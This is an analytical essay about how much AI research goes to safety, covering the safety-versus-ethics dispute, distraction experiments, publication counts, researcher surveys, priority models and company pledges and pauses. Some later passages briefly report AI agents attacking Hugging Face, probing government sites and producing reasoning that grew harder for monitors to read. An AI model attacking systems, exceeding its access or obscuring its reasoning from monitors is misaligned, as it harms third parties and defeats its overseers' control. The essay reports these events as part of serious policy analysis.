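A broader definition of safety would not satisfy some critics either. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US vice president, called for attention to the full range of AI risks, from those facing humanity as a whole to those facing vulnerable groups. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that her speech still centered policy on "safe AI". *Whose Safety?* (2026), which measures how often papers name Black communities, warns that readers could mistake its findings for an argument that safety research should take in research on race without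 changing how it defines problems. Safety researchers might then treat wrongful accusations as an error rate to reduce, while the accused parents might ask whether the state should use such a program at all.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed work to see how narrow safety research is in practice. In November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords included words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", then followed citations from 11 influential papers. This gave them 2,783 papers, of which they kept 383 after reading.

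Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data or corrupted images. Lack of monitoring came next, followed by misspecified systems, lack of control, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks, changing data and undesirable behaviour. A few papers in the smallest group, undesirable behaviour, discussed existential risk directly, making theoretical arguments about superintelligent systems. They conclude that safety research is much broader than existential risk and continues the tradition of ordinary engineering safety.

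The search may exaggerate that breadth. A statistician's paper on making a classifier robust to bad labels would match a search keyword even if he had never thought about AI safety. The review also left out most preprints and online forums such as LessWrong, where people concerned about existential risk often publish.

The review does not answer Lazar and Nelson either. Research on noisy images deals with present technology, but not with discrimination or surveillance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded papers tied to one application, which probably removed many studies of welfare, policing and hiring. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how much attention published safety research paid to social harms, although they are good evidence that most of it was not about extinction.

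### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

The best-known proponents of the crowding-out claim are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, and the linguist Emily Bender. Gebru wrote in *Wired* that effective altruism was pushing a "dangerous brand" of AI safety. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna urged readers of *Scientific American* to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype". In 2023 the editors of *Nature* similarly told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*.

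Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, set out the argument that because talent, funding and attention are finite, an overriding focus on unlikely catastrophes diverts them from harms that marginalised communities already suffer. On this view, these communities have to wait for justice until researchers have dealt with speculative risks. Hanna and Bender add that talk of extinction suits technology companies.

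In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider the claim that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. Each step of this claim needs support. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did create hype, the hype would not necessarily distract anyone from present harms. They accept, however, that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could have that effect.

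In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the part of the argument that concerns public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with hypotheses registered in advance. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

In each study, one group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential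 risks changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
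| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large change. The adjustment allows for the number of hypotheses.)

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the last six changes would be negative. Only the change in Study 2 is, a drop of 0.42 that just missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The drop did not recur in the larger Study 3. A rough calculation from that study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 gives a plausible range of −0.18 to +0.40 for the change, so a drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely. Participants in all groups of Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential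 harm, and more likely to cause it.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people less concerned about bias or misinformation. It doesn't show what years of such coverage would do, and it reveals very little about research budgets, because a participant can rate both kinds of danger as very serious, but money a foundation spends on one can't be spent on the other. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

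Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, citing the study as proof that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true".

Testing the claim about institutions would require different data, such as a funder's grants before and after it made existential risk a priority, compared with those of similar funders that did not. The source of the money would also matter, because a donor who funds research on existential risk might otherwise have paid for malaria nets, in which case fairness research has lost nothing. Crowding out is more plausible for a minister's time or a summit's agenda, because both have fixed limits and everybody competes for them.

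### How separate are the two communities?

If safety and ethics researchers regularly worked together, it would matter less which group received the money. Roytburg and Miller looked for such cooperation in 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety terms from their list, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 (9.5%) both.

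They then examined collaborations among people who had written at least two of the papers, and report that 83.1% were between people on the same side. If two groups of similar size collaborated at random, the figure would be about half. Some of the gap is unsurprising, because people usually write papers with colleagues who share their speciality. A comparison with two other neighbouring fields would show whether the gap is unusual.

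The 83.1% figure also hides a large middle group, since 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the analysis (51%) had used terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller's separate percentages for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) are consistent with 83.1% only if every author belongs to one side or the other, so the calculation seems to have left out these mixed authors or assigned them to a side. But an author with nine safety papers and one ethics paper counts as mixed, so the share who really work on both may be far below 51%.

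Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from a few people writing many papers. The evidence for distance between the fields is clearer, since 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

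Co-authorship doesn't show whether people read each other's work. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from earlier collections, laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, with access to the full text of all but 19 papers, rated how much each paper engaged with the other field's positions and how much it combined the two fields' concerns. It rated 95.4% of the papers low on both. The other 163 divided as follows (the two figures for coexistence are calculated from the published percentages).

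| Relation to the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontation: argues against its positions without combining concerns | 26 | 6 |
| Coexistence: combines concerns without discussing its positions | 24 | 48 |
| Bridging: does both | 21 | 38 |

Open hostility is thus very rare in the literature, though ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the 95.4% "disengagement" and define it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores don't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on corrupted images, for example, has no particular reason to discuss welfare fraud.

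The ratings are also uncertain. The researchers' scores for a sample of 272 papers at first agreed only modestly with the model's (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the higher figures don't measure independent agreement.

Bender disputes the idea of a split in a 2023 post titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". Someone who thinks the two groups never formed one field has no reason to regret the distance between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't insist on a merger either, since separate communities can preserve different ideas, but they recommend cooperation on particular problems.

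### Are severe scenarios too uncertain?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the ordering for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight Institute, they distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, so further measurements settled whether it would hit. No measurement can settle a forecast that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening within a decade, because the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet.

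They call a risk "speculative" if it might be zero and research could tell us whether it is. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They expect organisations to give AI systems power only gradually. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it breaks traffic laws or steals, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before they trust it with anything important.

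If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, other harms matter far more, including entrenched discrimination, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and damage to democracy. These harms come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. Both writers think such harms are unlikely to be existential but still extremely serious.

The asteroid example supports research more than neglect, because astronomers responded to the 2% figure by measuring until they knew the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that research can show whether the assumptions behind the catastrophic scenarios hold. Their argument is therefore stronger against drastic policies than against the 2021 paper's call for research.

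The Hugging Face breach weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's account of gradual trust, because the agents did damage before anyone had trusted them with real work. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected progress in AI to make deception easier to detect, but Astra's written reasoning became harder to monitor. But they placed the main defences outside the model, in measures such as better cybersecurity, which might have stopped the agents.

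*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes the technology normal. It suggests that the essay's policies may still be right, because AI is not normal and defenders will need to keep up with attackers. A reviewer on the legal website Jotwell argues that the essay gives no reason to oppose laws against harms that AI causes now, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

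Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their general position. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track", and recommends resilience and wider use of AI. Another article on the Knight Institute's website asks whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, and its subtitle urges readers not to skip "the hard work of AI governance".

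### Shared problems and real conflicts

Some research would be useful regardless of which harms take priority, and the best example is research on testing. Among the 163 papers that deal with both ethics and safety, about three quarters of those from each side discuss what evidence is needed to support a claim of safety. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that tools meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may detect only words such as "not". A better theory of testing would improve both audits for discrimination and tests for deception.

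Another shared problem arises when many organisations use the same model. Suppose 50 employers screen applicants with one program. An applicant the program misjudges loses 50 chances at a job, and a criminal who finds a backdoor in it can get into 50 companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers on collective risks of this kind among the 163.

Present harms may also make catastrophes more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of today's systems can magnify other existential risks. For example, if people have stopped trusting the news, they may ignore warnings in a severe pandemic. The paper proposes mechanisms like this without estimating how likely they are, so it gives people worried about extinction a reason to care about misinformation but no basis for deciding how much weight to give it.

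In other cases, a measure that reduces one harm increases another. Researchers have found that some methods for reducing toxic language bias models against marginalised groups. This can happen if a filter learns to associate a group's name with abuse because the two often appear together, and so removes harmless sentences about the group. Others have proved that making a model both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Preventing misuse can also conflict with privacy. To recognise a request for a phishing email, a model would need more information about the sender, and giving a model access to everyone's personal information creates a new danger.

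The sharpest conflict concerns open models, which anyone can download and change. Narayanan and Kapoor want these models widely available because they fear that a few companies or governments will otherwise hold too much power. They admit that wide availability could release an uncontrollable superintelligence, if one is possible. Restricting the models would reduce that danger but concentrate power further. They doubt that a compromise would work, although they think some measures, such as greater transparency, help in either case.

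Suppose, with invented figures, that restrictions do 20 units of harm to society by concentrating power and would prevent 1,000 units of harm if uncontrollable systems are possible. The restrictions are worthwhile if the probability of such systems is above 2%, so someone who puts it at 5% will support them and someone who puts it at 0.5% will oppose them. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust using probability estimates to set policy, and nobody can measure this probability well enough to settle the dispute. But a government that doesn't estimate it still has to decide whether companies may release their most capable models.

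## How much research goes to safety, and how much should?

Research on severe hazards and present harms together makes up only a small share of published AI research. The size of that share depends on how safety research is defined, because counts differ on whether to include, for example, a paper on biased hiring software.

### About 2% on a broad definition

The best-known figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a group at Georgetown University that tracks scientific publications. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023. The field grew by 312% in that time, but AI research as a whole grew too, so safety still made up only about 2% of it. Safety articles were cited 28 times on average, compared with 16 for all AI articles.

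ETO counts research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains how it found such articles:

1. Staff read a set of articles and marked which ones fitted the definition, which they refined several times along the way.
2. ETO collected simple rules, mostly involving keywords, for predicting the staff's marks. It kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it picked out really were about safety.
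3. The rules gave rough labels to a larger set of articles, and ETO trained a classifier on those labels.
4. After a test on articles held back for the purpose, the classifier sorted every English-language AI article in ETO's database.

The definition covers robustness, monitoring and alignment, but also bias, explainability and cooperation between people and machines. It is narrower than the 2021 agenda in leaving out the use of AI to detect network intruders, which belongs to one of the twelve problems Hendrycks and colleagues listed. It also leaves out research agendas, so their own paper would not count.

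ETO calls its numbers estimates, and a later table suggests they are rough. In the earlier count, American organisations contributed to 30% of the 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 American articles. A growing field should have produced more articles in the later period, so ETO has probably changed its data or its classifier. Safety's share of AI research also varies by country. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported 2% for the world from ETO's first count, but 5% for American authors between 2017 and 2021.

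### Up to 8% at three leading conferences

A 2026 forum post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, reports a newer count of a smaller set of papers. A language model used the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted by the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 to classify each paper as AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place.

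The measured rise is probably steeper than the real one. The model classified only nine papers from 2019 as safety research, though these conferences accepted many papers on adversarial attacks that year, which Hendrycks and colleagues would have counted. The post's safety category covers advanced models and misalignment, so the model presumably put most work on image classifiers in other categories. Part of the growth may therefore come from researchers switching to language models, where the same kind of work is more likely to be classified as safety.

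The post divides the safety papers into 17 subjects, so readers can see how much the total depends on a few of them.

| What counts as safety | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 subjects | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| All except alignment training | 1,871 | 3.4% |
| All except alignment training and interpretability | 1,214 | 2.2% |
| Only dangerous capabilities, monitoring, scheming, control and deliberately flawed test models | 156 | 0.3% |

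Someone who agrees with Hendrycks and Mazeika about human feedback might reject many of the 457 papers on alignment training, because such training also makes models more useful. Others, who worry mainly about AI systems that deceive their developers, might accept only the last row. Control, or restraining a model that may be working against its developers, accounts for nine papers in eight years, but much of this work appears in workshops, preprints and blog posts rather than at the main conferences.

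The count also provides some evidence on Hendrycks's strategy of winning over ordinary machine learning researchers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The post probably misses about a tenth of such links, but most of the growth still came from outside the older safety community. Nobody has measured how much of the new work is relevant to the dangers that worried Hendrycks, and according to the post, language models judge this badly.

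Papers are also a poor measure of effort inside companies, which keep much of their research secret. *Safety blogs* tried to estimate the safety share of what the leading laboratories publish, but it had only 59 posts from OpenAI over ten years and had to judge each by its title. Even a perfect count would not show how a company divided its staff and computers, because companies choose what to announce.

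### What researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times. The first round appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and asked, "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?"

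| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Wanted more priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 47% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

(In 2023 only 1,329 of the respondents answered this question.)

Zhang and colleagues warned that the jump after 2016 might come from a different definition of safety. But almost all the questions in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) were identical to those of 2016, and it got nearly the same result as Zhang and colleagues, which makes that explanation less likely. In 2023 AI Impacts also gave two groups different definitions of safety research and found no significant difference between their answers. Opinion seems to have shifted before 2020 and hardly moved afterwards,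 even after ChatGPT appeared.

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian financial news article, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses, and removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

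A response rate of 10% leaves a lot of room for error. If 72% of those who answered want more safety research but only 40% of the others do, the true figure is about 43%, short of a majority. In the 2023 round most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about age or country, but nobody knows the opinions of people who didn't answer. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled. Grace answers criticism of the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Much of the public argument, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, has been about the survey's estimates of human extinction, which are harder to take at face value than an opinion about research priorities.

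The larger difficulty is that "more" doesn't specify an amount, so a researcher who wants to raise the share from 2% to 3% gives the same answer as one who wants to raise it to a third. The respondents also disagree about whether AI should advance more slowly. When asked in 2024 which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower.

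The survey respondents also rank the dangers differently from the 2021 paper. In the 2024 round, 83% found it substantially or extremely concerning that AI could spread false information, while 46% said the same of powerful AI systems with badly chosen goals. In the 2023 round, about 55% thought that public concern about future risks from AI was largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research. Many of those who want more safety research are probably thinking of the present harms described in the previous section.

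A smaller poll suggests that opinion on the pace of progress may have changed since. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily. Even with a random sample, the combined figure of about 55% would have a margin of error of ten percentage points. The poll also followed weeks of alarming news, so it can't show whether the change will last.

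### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Surveys of opinion don't show where another researcher would do the most good. To work that out, people in effective altruism compare problems on three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a problem, neglectedness is how few people work on it, and tractability is how much progress extra work would bring. The usual definitions make the three multiply neatly:

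Good done per extra researcher = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / % increase in researchers) × (% increase in researchers / extra researcher).

The terms in the middle cancel out, leaving the good done per extra researcher. Suppose solving a problem would prevent 10,000 units of harm, and a 1% increase in researchers would solve 0.2% of it. If 100 people already work on the problem, one more is a 1% increase and prevents 20 units of harm. If 1,000 do, one more is a 0.1% increase and prevents 2 units.

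Hendrycks and colleagues used these three factors for the ratings in their appendix, but neglect and tractability are hard to separate because researchers often abandon a subject when they stop making progress. In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks gives the example of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. It was once very popular in alignment research but had become neglected by 2021, perhaps because it was not very tractable. A newcomer who chose it only because few others worked on it could have wasted their time.

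Ratings of how neglected a subject is also go out of date. In the conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023 and now has 657 papers, more than any other subject. Someone choosing a subject in 2026 should check the current numbers instead of relying on ratings from 2021.

*Expert Survey* (2025) had researchers rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security for importance and tractability. It warns that funders without such guidance may follow the most visible laboratories and crowd out more useful work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes access as an obstacle to studying systems already in use. It argues that access designed for outside researchers will probably require protection from legal liability, and that without such access this research will have to rely on public-private partnerships.

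*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in several rounds so that they can reconsider their judgements, to assess how important AI risks are. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. Catastrophic outcomes included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. These are very different disasters, since the Flash Crash of 2010 briefly erased about ten times that much money without killing anyone. The results support the view that experts consider many of the risks serious, but they don't show that experts gave each of the 18 more than a 10% chance of killing a million people.

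### Why neglect does not settle the share

If an extra researcher would achieve more in safety than in capabilities, the field should move some people to safety. As they move, safety becomes less neglected and each additional person adds less. The field should stop moving people when an extra researcher would achieve as much in either area. The low share of research that goes to safety today does not show what the share would be at that point.

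A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose that each doubling of a field's researchers adds the same amount of value, and let s be the share of researchers who work on safety. The total value is

w × ln(s) + (1 − w) × ln(1 − s),

where w, between 0 and 1, is the importance of progress in safety relative to progress in capabilities. One more safety researcher then adds value in proportion to w/s, and one more capabilities researcher in proportion to (1 − w)/(1 − s). The two are equal when s = w, so the best share is simply w. The table compares two people who disagree about w, and shows how many times as much an extra researcher achieves in safety as in capabilities.

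| Share now in safety | If w = 10% | If w = one third |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.4 | 24.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 4.5 |
| One third | 0.2 | 1 |

If 2% of research goes to safety, both people want to move more researchers into it. If 10% does, one wants to stop moving them, while the other still thinks an extra safety researcher is worth more than four extra capabilities researchers. Counting papers can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how severe the hazards are and how much research can do about them.

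The model leaves out research that advances both safety and capabilities, and the time it takes to train new researchers. It also assumes that returns diminish smoothly. If a problem needs a large team before it yields anything, the first extra researchers may achieve nothing and the fiftieth may achieve a lot. Even if the model accounted for all this, we couldn't work out how much research should go to safety from how much does now.

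### Two calls for a third

Hendrycks said in the Alignment Newsletter that he thought more than a third of machine learning researchers should work on safety, a figure he and his co-authors had left out of their paper. He argued that the paper lists many problems, any one of which would leave systems unsafe if unsolved, and that the field should take AI safety at least as seriously as engineers take the safety of nuclear power plants. These are reasons to want thousands of safety researchers, but he does not explain why the share should be a third rather than a tenth.

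Three years later Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues made a similar demand in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024). They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which they described as comparable to the funding for capabilities. They contrasted that share with an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety.

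The two proposals could have very different effects because leading companies spend much of their research money on computing power. A hypothetical company with a $10 billion research budget might spend $1 billion on researchers and $9 billion on computing. If a third of its researchers worked on safety but got only 5% of the computing power, it would spend about $780 million on safety, or 8% of the budget. It would meet Hendrycks's target but miss the other by a wide margin. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* accordingly lists a safety team's headcount and its computing power as separate resources.

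The *Science* proposal is also broader, since "ethical use" covers much of the work on present harms that the 2021 paper left to others. A company could satisfy it with research on fairness, and could probably also count training its chatbots to be more helpful as safety. Any fixed share gives companies a reason to relabel what they already do, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. A target therefore needs an agreed definition and somebody outside the company to apply it.

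In the conference count, safety's 8.3% share in 2026 was 999 papers, so a third would have been about 4,000. The number of safety papers has grown more than fourfold since 2019, so the goal is not absurd. But the easiest way to reach it would be to reward safety papers in general, and it is doubtful that many of the additional 3,000 would address the severe hazards Hendrycks had in mind.

In the simple model above, a third is the right share for safety for someone who thinks progress in safety is half as important as progress in capabilities. That opinion is defensible, and a round number is easier to campaign for than a formula, but people who reject the opinion may still agree that 2% is too low.

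### The cost of slower progress

Researchers who move to safety give up other work. If that work would have helped to build models that discover medicines or make poor countries richer, people will get those benefits later, and some will die waiting. No one will be able to identify the victims, but their deaths are as real as those from an accident, and a field that counts only the harm done by AI will overlook them.

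The most careful recent version of this argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did more than almost anyone to publicize the dangers of superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks what would be best for people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient whose illness is otherwise fatal, since everyone alive today will die without a drastic advance in medicine. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a person who doesn't play is safe. The patient may reasonably accept a high risk, and a long delay is dangerous too.

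Bostrom's argument is mainly about delay, so its strength here depends on how much a shift towards safety would slow progress. Christiano guessed that 10% more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by about 3%. If the same relation holds in reverse, cutting their number from 96 in every 100 researchers to 67 would slow progress by about a tenth, so ten years of progress would take a little over eleven years. Moving a third of the computing power as well would presumably cause more delay.

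About 60 million people die each year. If the lost progress would have prevented a tenth of these deaths for 1.2 years, it would have saved roughly 7 million lives. To save as many on average, the additional safety research would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by about 0.09 percentage points. If the lost progress would have prevented every death, the research would have to lower that chance by 0.9 points. People who think the chance of such a catastrophe is 10% will find even the larger reduction modest. Those who put it at one in 10,000, or 0.01%, will think even the smaller one is impossible, because it exceeds the entire risk.

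The calculation counts the death of a child and the death of a ninety-year-old equally. It leaves out the longer and richer lives that Bostrom hopes for, which would strengthen the case for speed, and everyone who would be born later if humanity survives, which would strengthen the case for caution. Bostrom excludes future generations on purpose, but someone who cares about them as much as about people alive today will accept only a much lower risk than he would.

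Slower capabilities research may delay cures less than supposed, because a new drug still needs years of trials however quickly a model finds it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a severe accident can create enough unease to keep people from enjoying a technology's benefits, and mention Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If a year of safety research prevents an accident that would have set the field back ten years, patients get treatments sooner. But this argument applies only to accidents that safety research would have prevented, and the Boeing crashes show that it would not prevent all of them.

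Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly for safety work before using it fully, because that is when such work is likely to be most productive. The pause would achieve little without researchers who already knew how to use it.

### What companies promised and what they did

The Delphi experts said that developers of general-purpose AI and those who govern it have the greatest responsibility for dealing with the risks. Some developers have made promises specific enough to check.

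In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. That amount was fixed, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of today's supply is less than 7% of next year's and about 2% of the following year's. In May 2024 both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that it had never received anything close to the promised amount. Leike went on to work on alignment at Anthropic, so his departure from OpenAI was not a loss to the field.

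In a revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to continue developing a model without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. But under a rule of this kind, none of the leading companies would have to stop when they are close together, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

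Six months later the companies stopped some of their work. On 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) said the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after further incidents. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

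These pauses are better evidence of the companies' priorities than the 2023 pledge, because they delay each company in a race it does not want to lose. They also fit the criticism in the 2021 paper that organisations attend to safety after something has gone wrong. Most of the pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI has introduced GPT-6.2 Astra since shelving GPT-6.1. A pause also does not by itself fund research. If the engineers spend the time repairing access controls, the company becomes safer but the share of research devoted to safety does not change.

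Some employees don't think the companies are doing enough. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. One resignation is weak evidence of what his former colleagues believe, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic's safety work has suffered.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

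The promise about evaluators is a smaller commitment than a promise of a fifth of a company's computing power, but it could make larger promises easier to enforce. Outsiders had no good way to find out how much computing power OpenAI's safety team received, and learned of the shortfall only when people left. An evaluator working in the company's offices could ask for that figure every month, if their agreement with the company covers budgets as well as models.
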